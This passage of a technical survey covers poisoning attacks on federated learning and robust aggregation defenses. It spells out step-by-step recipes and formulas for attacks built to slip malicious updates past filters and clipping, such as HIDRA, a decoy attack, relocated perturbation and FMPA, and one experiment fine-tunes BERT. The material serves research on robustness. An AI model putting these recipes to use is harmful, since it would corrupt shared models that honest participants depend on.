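Other papers print the Min-Sum constraint differently without presenting it as a new version. Zhang and colleagues' formula adds up the squared distances between all pairs of honest updates, although their description in words matches the original. Taken literally, with 50 known updates, the formula would allow a shift seven times as long as the typical noise if each pair counts once, or ten times if each pair counts twice. *FedGraM* (2025) requires the sum of the malicious update's distances to the honest updates to be no larger than the largest distance between any two honest updates. By the triangle inequality, the distances to those two updates alone add up to at least that much, so with three or more different honest updates the constraint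 can almost never be satisfied. The code behind these papers may well be correct, but anyone comparing published Min-Sum results needs to check which constraint the experiments used.

### Longer local training shrinks the shift

In most early tests of these attacks, clients sent single gradients or updates from very little training. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *FedReview* that this makes the attacks look stronger than they are in practice, where clients often make several passes over their data before sending an update. With five passes, they found Min-Max ineffective on Purchase and on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, even though the server simply averaged the updates.

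Their explanation applies to the inverse unit vector, which turns the attack into inner product manipulation with $\varepsilon = \gamma/\lVert\bar g\rVert - 1$, which changes each round. Under Min-Sum, $\varepsilon$ is positive only if the distance from the mean to the farthest honest update exceeds the length of the mean. Longer local training may well make a positive $\varepsilon$ less likely, because the noise from different batches partly cancels while the common direction builds up. Zheng and colleagues measured an $\varepsilon$ between −1 and 2 for Min-Max on Purchase, and found in separate tests that the attack did serious harm only when $\varepsilon$ exceeded 2. With 20 percent malicious clients and $\varepsilon = 2$, the plain mean still moves the model in the right direction, with steps 40 percent of their normal size.

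The finding agrees with Fang and colleagues' earlier observation that more local training steps weaken directed deviation. It does not show that robust rules are safe, because small shifts can harm a robust rule more than plain averaging. In the MNIST tests by Xu and colleagues, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 3.7 points under the plain mean and by 29.7 points under Multi-Krum.

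## Spectral filters and the attacks on them

Min-Max and Min-Sum keep malicious updates within the distances that separate honest ones. These distances are large in a large model. But the malicious clients in both attacks all send the same vector, so they push together in one direction, while each honest client's noise points in its own direction. A server using a spectral filter finds the direction along which the updates vary most and removes the updates furthest out along it. The best-known filter of this kind greatly weakened the strongest attacks on iid data. Later attacks defeated both this filter and others with stronger guarantees.

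### How a coordinated shift shows up as variance

Let $\varepsilon = m/n$ be the malicious share of the clients. (In inner product manipulation the same letter stood for a multiplier.) If all malicious updates lie at distance $\gamma$ from the honest mean, the plain mean moves by $\varepsilon\gamma$, and the shift contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^2$ to the variance along the line between the two groups. To move the mean by a distance $b$, the attacker needs $\gamma = b/\varepsilon$, which contributes

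$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,b^2 .$$

When a fifth of the clients are malicious and send identical updates, moving the mean by 1 adds 4 to the variance. The variance increases further if the malicious updates differ from one another.

A Little Is Enough shows why measuring variance can expose an attack that measuring distance misses. Suppose honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 10,000 parameters, and the attacker shifts every parameter by $\sigma$. The shift is $100\sigma$ long, about as long as the noise in an honest update, so Krum can't tell malicious updates from honest ones. But honest updates typically vary by only $\sigma$ along the direction of the shift, so a shift of $100\sigma$ stands out there.

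The server has to find this direction from the updates themselves, which is harder when there are few clients. Each honest update contributes about $d\sigma^2/n$ to the variance along the direction of its own noise. A malicious group shifted by $z$ standard deviations contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)z^2 d\sigma^2$, which is larger only if $z > 1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, $z$ must exceed about 0.35. A smaller shift can stay hidden, but it does less harm. Even if the server dropped ten honest updates and kept all the malicious ones, a shift of 0.35 standard deviations would move the average by only $0.09\sigma$, compared with a largest possible shift of $0.42\sigma$ for the trimmed mean with the same share of attackers.

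### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built their defense, Divide-and-Conquer, on this idea. They considered the full computation too demanding for models with millions of parameters, so the server works on a random sample of the parameters.

1. It picks $b$ of the $d$ parameters at random and keeps only these values from each update.
2. It subtracts the mean of the shortened updates from each of them.
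3. It stacks the results into an $n \times b$ matrix and computes the top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction of greatest variance.
4. It gives each client the outlier score $\langle g_i - \mu, v\rangle^2$, where $g_i$ is the shortened update and $\mu$ the mean.
5. It removes the $c\,m$ clients with the highest scores, where $c$ is a setting chosen by the operator.
6. It repeats all this with new random samples and averages the full updates of the clients that survived every repetition.

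The experiments used samples of 10,000 parameters and a single repetition, so they did not test the last step. With a single repetition, the scores also ignore every parameter outside the sample, and in a model with a million parameters, the sample misses any given one 99 percent of the time. The earlier attack on a single parameter would therefore usually go unnoticed, however large the change. The server would need about 300 repetitions for a 95 percent chance of sampling that parameter at least once. The tests of Divide-and-Conquer did not include such an attack.

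### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee compares the distribution of honest updates, with mean $\mu_h$, to the distribution of malicious ones, with mean $\mu_m$. It assumes that neither group has a standard deviation above $\sigma_{\max}$ in any direction. If

$$\lVert \mu_h - \mu_m\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\,\sigma_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon},$$

the lemma states that some cut-off separates the scores. Less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest updates score above it, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the malicious ones score below it. With a fifth of the clients malicious, the two means must be at least $5.5\,\sigma_{\max}$ apart.

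The proof first shows that the gap between the means dominates the variance, so $v$ points roughly along the line between them. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many updates in each group can lie far from their own mean. The printed proof drops a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ at this point, which arises because the scores measure distance from the mean of all updates, and the malicious updates pull that mean towards themselves. With the factor restored, the argument works at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for a gap of about $7.9\,\sigma_{\max}$, but at $5.5\,\sigma_{\max}$ the lemma fails for some lopsided distributions. The required gap grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half.

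Two other conditions of the lemma matter more in practice. It gives no protection against malicious updates that lie closer than the required gap. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found in experiments that such updates do little harm, but the proof doesn't establish this. The lemma also assumes that the malicious updates have limited variance, although attackers can send any updates they like.

### The adaptive attack and the results on iid data

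To test Divide-and-Conquer, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr adapted their attack on Multi-Krum. The attacker searches for the scaling factor $\gamma$ at which the defense keeps the largest number of malicious updates. The attacker sees every honest update and knows the algorithm, but doesn't know which parameters the server will sample.

The table gives attack impact in percentage points when 20 percent of clients are malicious and the attacker has full knowledge. The first figure is for Divide-and-Conquer, and the second is for whichever older rule did best under that attack.

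| Attack | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Purchase | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed deviation | 3.2 / 7.0 | 3.3 / 8.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| A Little Is Enough | 3.0 / 5.9 | 1.7 / 6.8 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Best attack tailored to an older rule | 4.3 / 36.8 | 3.4 / 32.5 | 0.9 / 3.4 | 1.8 / 2.5 |
| Min-Max | 3.5 / 27.8 | 2.5 / 21.9 | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Min-Sum | 2.0 / 16.9 | 2.2 / 10.4 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 2.2 |
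| Adaptive attack | 6.1 / – | 6.3 / – | 1.8 / – | 1.9 / – |

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the largest impact fell from 36.8 points to 6.1, leaving the model at 61.5 percent accuracy. The gains on Purchase and MNIST were small because the best older rule under each attack lost at most 3.4 points there. The adaptive attack was the strongest against Divide-and-Conquer on all four tasks, so testing only the older attacks would have overstated the defense's robustness. When the server used 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the largest impact with AlexNet was 3.4 points, compared with 14.0 for the best older rule.

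Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also recorded which updates the server kept. On CIFAR-10, only the adaptive attack regularly got malicious updates past the filter, by keeping them close to the mean of the honest updates. On MNIST, the A Little Is Enough attack sometimes got past the filter with a large shift but still did little damage, probably because its direction works poorly for that task.

### Why the filter fails on FEMNIST

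On the non-iid handwriting data, the result depends on what the attacker can see. Without an attack, Divide-and-Conquer reached 86.6 percent accuracy. The attacks had the following impacts, in percentage points:

| Attacker | Best tailored | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 48.1 | 13.8 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Partial knowledge | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When the attacker has full knowledge, Min-Sum leaves the model at 7.3 percent accuracy. Honest updates from different writers point in many directions, so the direction of greatest variance may reflect unusual handwriting instead of an attack. In that case, the server removes honest clients and keeps malicious ones.

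When the attacker had only partial knowledge, Divide-and-Conquer did better than the older rules. Its lowest accuracy was 73.9 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for Krum, the best of the others. It is unclear why the attacker's knowledge matters so much here. An attacker that sees only its own clients' updates may miss the most unusual writers, whose updates would have justified a larger shift.

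Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried resampling, a method for making non-iid updates more alike before aggregation. Resampling increased the damage, and Min-Max then lowered accuracy by 79.1 points when the attacker had partial knowledge. They attribute this to resampling increasing the number of malicious updates the server processes.

### A decoy that protects the other attackers

Divide-and-Conquer finds only one direction per repetition and does not search again after removing updates. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, exploit this with a decoy. They choose a random vector of zeros and ones and its complement, which has a one wherever the first has a zero. These two vectors are perpendicular on any sample of parameters. One malicious client sends the decoy, an update very far from the mean along the first vector, and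 the others send updates at 2 percent of that distance along the second.

The decoy accounts for most of the variance, so the server scores all clients along the decoy's direction, where the other malicious updates look ordinary. The server removes the decoy and some honest clients, then includes the other malicious updates in the average. The attacker can shift the average as far as it likes by moving the decoy further out. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a decoy 1,000 times as far from the mean as a typical honest update would shift the average by almost five times that typical distance.

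The attack breaks the lemma's assumption about the variance of malicious updates. In a test on 1,000 parameters from one training step on CIFAR-10, the server kept every malicious update except the decoy. Choudhary and colleagues did not train a model under this attack, but given the geometry, it almost certainly works on the algorithm as published. The decoy is easy to spot by its length, so the server could weaken the attack considerably by also limiting the length of updates.

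### Weak and strong aggregators

Repeating the search after every removal counters the decoy, because the remaining malicious updates then dominate the variance. Filters that do this have much better proven guarantees. Choudhary and colleagues sort robust rules by their bias, the largest distance an attacker can put between the rule's output and the mean of the honest updates. In the table, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction, and both columns omit constants and logarithmic factors.

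| Rule | Class | Worst-case bias | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | weak | $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | $nd$ |
| Filtering | strong | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | $\varepsilon n d^3$ |
| No-Regret | strong | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | $(n+d^3)\,d$ |
| Sum of squares | strong | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | polynomial, but impractical above about 10 parameters |
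| Tukey median | strong | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$ | NP-hard in $d$ |

A rule that treats parameters separately can let the attacker shift each one by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. Over $d$ parameters, these shifts combine to a distance that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A strong aggregator instead keeps the variance in every direction at or below a threshold $T$. By the earlier formula, this limits the shift to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon T/(1-\varepsilon)}$, whatever the number of parameters.

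In each pass of Filtering, the server computes the direction in which the updates vary most. If the variance along that direction is below $T$, the server returns the weighted average of the updates. Otherwise it reduces each update's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the mean along that direction, so that the furthest update's weight drops to zero, and starts another pass. No-Regret reduces the weights more gradually. Both methods need an estimate of $\sigma_{\max}^2$ from clean data, and published versions set $T$ between about 4.5 and 9 times that estimate so that the server doesn't remove honest updates.

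### Filtering in chunks

The exact computation takes time proportional to $d^3$. Choudhary and colleagues estimate about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, which would mean almost two months for a small network with 320,000. The practical versions of Filtering and No-Regret in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) avoid this by splitting each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters. The server filters each chunk as if it were a separate model and then joins the results. These versions had stopped all the earlier untargeted attacks tried on them.

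Splitting the update gives the attacker a separate allowance of bias in every chunk. HIDRA, the main attack in the paper by Choudhary and colleagues, uses up each allowance. For every chunk, the attacker shifts the average honest update along the inverse unit vector, towards and past zero. The scaling factor comes from a formula instead of a search:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{T - \sigma_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2}} .$$

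All malicious clients send the same vector. In the experiments, $T$ was about $4.5\,\sigma_{\max}^2$ and $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, so $\gamma$ is about $4.5\,\sigma_{\max}$ and the chunk's average moves by about $0.9\,\sigma_{\max}$. The variance is just below the threshold along the attack direction and lower in every other direction. The filter therefore stops at its first check without removing anything, and the server computes the plain mean.

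Different chunks contain different parameters, so their shifts are perpendicular and combine by Pythagoras' theorem. With $k$ chunks, the total shift is $\sqrt{k}$ times the shift in one chunk. The network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, so its total shift is about 18 times that of one chunk. Because the number of chunks is proportional to $d$, the total bias grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, the rate of a weak aggregator.

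### What HIDRA did to trained models

Choudhary and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and iid data. Each client made five passes over its data per round. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Data | Parameters | Filtering, full knowledge | Filtering, partial knowledge | No-Regret, full knowledge |
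|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 | not run (too slow) |

On MNIST, accuracy under Filtering fell from 94 to 7 percent. Choudhary and colleagues report several cases in which accuracy fell from over 80 percent to below 10. In the same setup, inner product manipulation and the directed deviation attack built for Krum reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. The researchers ran the attack built for the trimmed mean for only 20 rounds, and the filters removed every malicious update in those rounds.

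The measured bias also grew with the number of parameters almost exactly as the formula predicts. With only 5 percent malicious clients, HIDRA lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 percent. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell most sharply as the share of malicious clients rose from 10 to 20 percent.

The server in these tests used one fixed threshold for every chunk and every round, based on an upper estimate of the honest variance. Where honest updates vary less than this estimate, the attacker can deviate much further relative to their variance. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a separate threshold for each chunk would not change their analysis, since each would still have to exceed the honest variance by some factor. They are right about how the bias grows with $d$, but the experiments do not show how much accuracy a model would lose with tighter thresholds.

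### Is the bottleneck really computational?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that chunks are hard to avoid because any strong aggregator has to do about as much work as finding the direction of greatest variance. They prove this for a special family of inputs. Most of the vectors are honest and form a round cloud, while two equal groups of malicious vectors lie along two perpendicular directions, about as far from the center as the honest ones. The plain mean moves towards the two groups but a strong aggregator's output stays near the center of the cloud, so the difference between the outputs reveals which vectors are malicious. Subtracting one group's direction from the other's then gives the direction of greatest variance. A fast strong aggregator would therefore make it possible to find that direction quickly on such inputs.

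The argument shows that the two problems are about equally hard, but not that either is hard. The paper gives the best known running time for these inputs as the smaller of roughly $n^2 d$ and $d^3$. With 100 clients and 320,000 parameters, $n^2 d$ is about 3 billion operations, which take an ordinary computer seconds at most. The server can compute the inner product of every pair of centered updates and find the direction exactly from that 100 × 100 table. When it removes an update, it can adjust the table without going back to the full vectors. These experiments therefore did not need chunks, although the running time could matter in centralized training with very many gradients per step.

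Filtering whole updates would not make the bias independent of $d$ either, because $\sigma_{\max}$ can grow with the model. If the noise is independent between parameters, its total variance is $d\sigma^2$. The updates of $n$ clients can spread this over at most $n-1$ directions, so the largest variance is at least $d\sigma^2/(n-1)$. The bound for a strong aggregator then grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$. Under this assumption, with 100 clients and the threshold at the same multiple of the honest variance, filtering whole updates instead of chunks of 1,000 parameters could reduce the shift HIDRA achieves by only about a quarter. The reduction would be larger with many more clients.

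The slack in the threshold is probably the bigger weakness. HIDRA's vectors lie about 4.5 times the largest honest standard deviation from the mean, all on the same side, so a server that removes outliers without first checking a threshold could easily detect them. Divide-and-Conquer, which always removes a fixed number of updates, would probably catch most of them. Reviewers noted that the paper had not tested this. Choudhary and colleagues replied with the decoy attack and acknowledge that a specialized defense could detect HIDRA.

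### Faster filters without a threshold

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) proposes a filter called RandEigen that needs neither chunks nor a threshold. The server first uses a random projection to compress each update to roughly $100\ln d$ numbers, or about 1,250 for a model with $d = 260{,}000$ parameters, which approximately preserves the distances between updates. On each pass, it then estimates the direction of greatest variance by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix until the vector lines up with that direction. The server removes updates at random, with a higher probability the further out they lie along this direction, and always removes the furthest. It stops when the largest variance barely changes from one pass to the next, after $2n\varepsilon$ passes, or when fewer than $(1-5\varepsilon)n$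 updates remain.

Lee and colleagues tested it against HIDRA with 20 percent malicious clients. They fine-tuned the language model BERT for SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data | Attack | RandEigen | Filtering | No-Regret | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 94.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| | HIDRA | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
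| Fashion-MNIST | none | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| | HIDRA | 76.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| SST-2 | none | 92.5 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| | HIDRA | 92.7 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 44.8 |

The two older filters do about as badly as the plain mean, as expected if they remove nothing. RandEigen loses at most 4.3 points and takes about two seconds per step, compared with 36 to 40 for the older filters. All three filters withstood the directed deviation attack built for the trimmed mean.

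Lee and colleagues say that HIDRA fails against RandEigen because it is fitted to a sharp threshold, which RandEigen doesn't have. They did not fit a new attack to RandEigen, although their threat model lets the attacker know everything except the server's random choices. Their results show that RandEigen stops the existing attack, but not how well it would do against one designed for it. Lee and colleagues also exclude attacks that add only a small bias at each step but do serious harm over a whole training run, which is how A Little Is Enough was designed to work.

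The proof offers less reassurance than the claim of a near-optimal, dimension-free bound suggests. It requires $\varepsilon \le 1/12$ and limits the bias, on average over the server's random choices, to

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sigma_{\max} .$$

This does not depend on $d$, but it grows as the malicious share shrinks, from about $116\,\sigma_{\max}$ when one client in twelve is malicious to about $900\,\sigma_{\max}$ when one in a hundred is. For the image networks in the tests, the weak rate $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ gives about 148 and 51 at those two shares, ignoring constants. At the tested share of 20 percent, the proof does not apply, and the safeguard against removing too many updates has no effect because $(1-5\varepsilon)n$ is zero. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses RandEigen and calls its stopping condition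 a heuristic.

Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first strong aggregator whose running time is nearly proportional to $nd$, but theorists had already published algorithms with similar running times. Choudhary and colleagues mention two and consider neither practical. One takes time proportional to $nd/\varepsilon^6$, which multiplies the work by more than 15,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and relies on a solver that they say does not exist for large models. The analysis of the other assumes that the number of directions the attacker has corrupted is known.

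*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) also removes the threshold, using a filter that needs only an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. The server repeatedly reduces the weights of outlying updates until the total weight falls below $n-2m$. It then returns the average from the pass with the smallest maximum variance in any direction. HIDRA's formula for $\gamma$ requires a threshold, so it doesn't apply here. An attacker would have to search for the most harmful shift by simulating the filter, as in the adaptive attack on Divide-and-Conquer.

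## Attacks on defences that clip, cluster or remember past rounds

Most of the rules discussed so far treat each round separately. An attacker can exploit this, as A Little Is Enough does, by adding a bias that is too small to notice in one round but points the same way in every round. Suppose 20 honest clients send values for one parameter with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack shifts the server's result by 0.1 each round. The average of the honest values already varies by about 0.22 from round to round, which hides the shift. After 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 10, but the noise adds up to only about 2.2 because random errors partly cancel.

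Training partly counteracts this drift. As the model moves away from a minimum of the loss, the honest gradient grows and pushes it back. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, the model settles away from the minimum, at the point where the two forces balance.

In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura et al. (2022) tested how much A Little Is Enough, the usual baseline attack, depends on its shifts accumulating across rounds. They ran it against the trimmed mean, then ran a version that reversed the sign of the shift every round. The shifts were just as large, but training converged normally. In the original attack, consecutive shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, because the attacker computes them from standard deviations that change slowly.

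### What a server without a memory cannot learn

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness is unavoidable for a large class of rules. Their theorem covers every training method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names separately in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. For any such method there is a bowl-shaped loss $f$ on which, after $t$ rounds,

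$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_t)] - f(w^*) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{d\sigma^2}{c} .$$

Here $w^*$ is the best model, $d\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of the noise in an honest gradient, $c$ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and $C$ is a constant. The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so longer training does not remove the error.

A small example shows why it matters which client sent each value. In one system, all 25 clients are honest, and each sends 1 with probability 10 percent and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 0.1. In another, 20 honest clients always send 0, so the true gradient is 0. The other five are malicious and together send as many ones as the first system would typically produce. They fall short only in the roughly 3 percent of rounds when the first system would produce more than five. A server that ignores client identities receives almost the same values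 in both systems, so its result must be wrong by about 0.05 or more in one of them. Records of what each client sent in past rounds would show that the ones in the second system always come from the same five clients.

The theorem requires $m \ge 4(1 + \ln t)$, or at least 41 malicious clients for 10,000 rounds. It concerns a specially constructed loss, not the accuracy of a particular network. It also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If a different group could be malicious in each round, the bound would apply to every method, whether or not it remembers past rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names.

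### Client momentum and centered clipping

Their remedy has two parts. The first is the momentum described earlier, in which each honest client sends a running average of its gradients,

$$u_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,u_i ,$$

where $\beta$ is now the momentum coefficient, between 0 and 1. If the true gradient changes slowly, $\beta = 0.99$ reduces the noise to about 7 percent of its former length. A malicious bias that always points the same way does not shrink when averaged, so it stands out more clearly.

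The second part is centered clipping. The server takes its result from the previous round, $v_{t-1}$, as a reference point and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v_{t-1})\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v_{t-1}\rVert}\right).$$

If an update is within distance $\tau$ of the reference point, the server uses it in full. Otherwise, the server shortens the difference between the update and the reference point to length $\tau$.

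The five values in the first example were −54.1, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3. With a reference point of 1 and $\tau = 0.5$, their differences from the reference point are −55.1, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Clipping changes the first difference to −0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so they add up to −0.4 and the new result is $1 - 0.4/5 = 0.92$. The attacker would have achieved the same result by sending 0.5. If the honest clients kept sending the same values and the attacker kept pulling the result down, the reference point would settle at 0.9, compared with an honest average of 1.025.

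Clipping also keeps some information from unusual clients, which Krum and the median can discard. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that this matters even without an attacker. They trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with one image per client in each round. Median-based rules learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75 percent accuracy, while centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to that accuracy.

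In theory, with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient falls towards zero as training continues, even with malicious clients. The guarantee for any single round is weak. For centered clipping, it requires that at most 10 percent of clients be malicious. At that share, even after many clipping steps, the bound allows an error about 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants.

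The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious for inner product manipulation and five for the other attacks. With momentum, centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attacker under both A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation. Without momentum, every robust rule tested, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under A Little Is Enough. This fits the theorem, because the reference point records what the server did in earlier rounds but not which client sent which update.

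### Placing the attack at the server's reference point

The malicious clients can calculate the reference point too. They receive every model, so if they know the learning rate $\eta$, they can compute $v_{t-1} = (w_{t-1} - w_t)/\eta$. For example, if a parameter fell from 2.00 to 1.95 at a learning rate of 0.1, its aggregate was 0.5.

Özfatura and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks start from the current honest average, which can be far from the reference point. Suppose the honest average is 3 away from the reference point, the attacker adds a perpendicular shift of 1, and the clipping threshold $\tau$ is 1. The malicious update is then $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ from the reference point. Clipping reduces the harmful shift to 0.32 and leaves 0.95 in the honest direction, so the malicious client mostly helps training. If the attacker adds the same shift to the reference point instead,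 the distance is 1 and clipping leaves the update unchanged.

Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, does the following in each round:

1. It computes the reference point $v_{t-1}$ and the average $\bar u$ of the honest clients' momentum vectors.
2. It forms the target $0.9\,v_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar u$.
3. It takes a vector of ones and removes the part that lies along the target, which leaves a perturbation direction perpendicular to it.
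4. It scales this direction to length 1, adds it to $v_{t-1}$ and sends the result from every malicious client.

The vector of ones is the same in every round, and momentum makes the target change slowly, so the shifts point in similar directions each round and accumulate. Once they reach the aggregate, they also move the next round's reference point.

A smaller $\tau$ does not solve the problem. With $\tau = 0.1$, the server shortens the malicious shift to a tenth of its length, but it also shortens most honest differences, and all that remains of the malicious shift is still harmful. Özfatura and colleagues found that shifts of length 1, 10 and 100 worked equally well against centered clipping. A check on angles would not easily catch the attack either. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the malicious update had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the reference point, compared with 0.07 for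 the honest average.

The table gives accuracy in percent on iid CIFAR-10, with five malicious clients out of 25. Centered clipping uses $\tau = 1$.

| Rule | $\beta$ | Inner product manipulation | A Little Is Enough | Relocated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | 0 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| | 0.9 | 86.3 | 80.1 | 46.2 |
| | 0.99 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 48.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 85.0 | 49.6 | 60.7 |
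| | 0.9 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 61.9 |
| | 0.99 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 65.9 |

With centered clipping and $\beta = 0.99$, the relocated attack leaves the model about 36 points less accurate than A Little Is Enough does. It is also stronger against the trimmed mean when clients use momentum. One reason is that momentum shrinks the standard deviations that determine the shift in A Little Is Enough but doesn't change the length of the relocated attack.

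Momentum still helps when there are few attackers. With one malicious client out of 25, centered clipping reached 60.4 percent accuracy without momentum and 85.1 percent with $\beta = 0.99$. With three malicious clients, accuracy reached only 65.9 percent with the same $\beta$.

The effect depends heavily on the task. At the same settings with five attackers, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 19.2 percent under the relocated attack and 59.0 percent under A Little Is Enough. On non-iid MNIST, accuracy was 97.7 percent under the relocated attack and 98.7 percent under A Little Is Enough.

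These results assume the attacker sees every honest update, but it hardly needs to. When the attacker used $v_{t-1}$ alone as the target, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under centered clipping was 40.1 percent at $\beta = 0.9$ and 57.0 percent at $\beta = 0.99$.

Özfatura and colleagues also propose a defense that makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts clients by how closely their updates align with the reference point, then forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each part of the ranking. It clips one group's average at a time and moves the reference point after each. At $\beta = 0.9$, this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to its level without an attack. The tests used the relocated attack and four older ones, none of them designed for the new defense.

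### Predicting the next honest model

The sequence of global models also shows where training is heading. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* uses this information in its flexible model poisoning attack (FMPA). The attacker has only the global models and the malicious clients' own data, and does not see the honest updates or the server's aggregation rule.

The attack starts with exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that gives more weight to recent values. For each parameter, the attacker keeps a smoothed value and a second one that smooths the first:

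$$s^{(1)}_t = \alpha w_t + (1-\alpha)s^{(1)}_{t-1}, \qquad s^{(2)}_t = \alpha s^{(1)}_t + (1-\alpha)s^{(2)}_{t-1} .$$

The forecast is

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \frac{2-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,s^{(1)}_t - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,s^{(2)}_t .$$

If a parameter has taken the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, then with $\alpha = 0.7$ and both smoothed values starting at 0, the forecast is 3.89. The attacker then turns the predicted model into a harmful one:

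1. It computes the updates that the malicious clients would honestly send and finds the largest distance $R$ between any of them and the predicted update, $\hat w_{t+1} - w_t$.
2. It trains a copy of the predicted model to make mistakes. The training loss penalizes the copy whenever the correct label has the highest probability, and also penalizes large changes to the parameters.
3. It stops when accuracy on held-out data falls to chance level, for example 10 percent for ten classes.
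4. If the resulting update is more than $R$ from the predicted update, it moves it back to within that distance. All malicious clients send this update.

The limit $R$ works much like the one in Min-Sum, but here training chooses the direction.

The paper reports accuracy losses relative to the accuracy without an attack, and the table converts its CIFAR-10 results into percentage points. These results are for iid data with 20 percent of the clients malicious. The strongest older attack was either Min-Max or Min-Sum under every aggregation rule.

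| Rule | FMPA | Strongest older attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 45.1 | 41.4 |
| Bulyan | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Median | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 48.7 | 44.9 |
| Centered clipping | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 8.2 | 4.4 |

Across three datasets and eight aggregation rules, FMPA did the most damage in 20 of 24 cases. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is mostly only a few points, so training the direction of the malicious update improves little on a well-chosen fixed direction. The paper describes clients that send ordinary updates instead of momentum, so the result for centered clipping does not test the full defence of Karimireddy and colleagues, which combines clipping with momentum.

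The forecast seems useful because it gave the most stable results of the three starting points. Starting from the latest global model gave poor results throughout, and starting from the average of the malicious clients' own models worked less well when there were few malicious clients.

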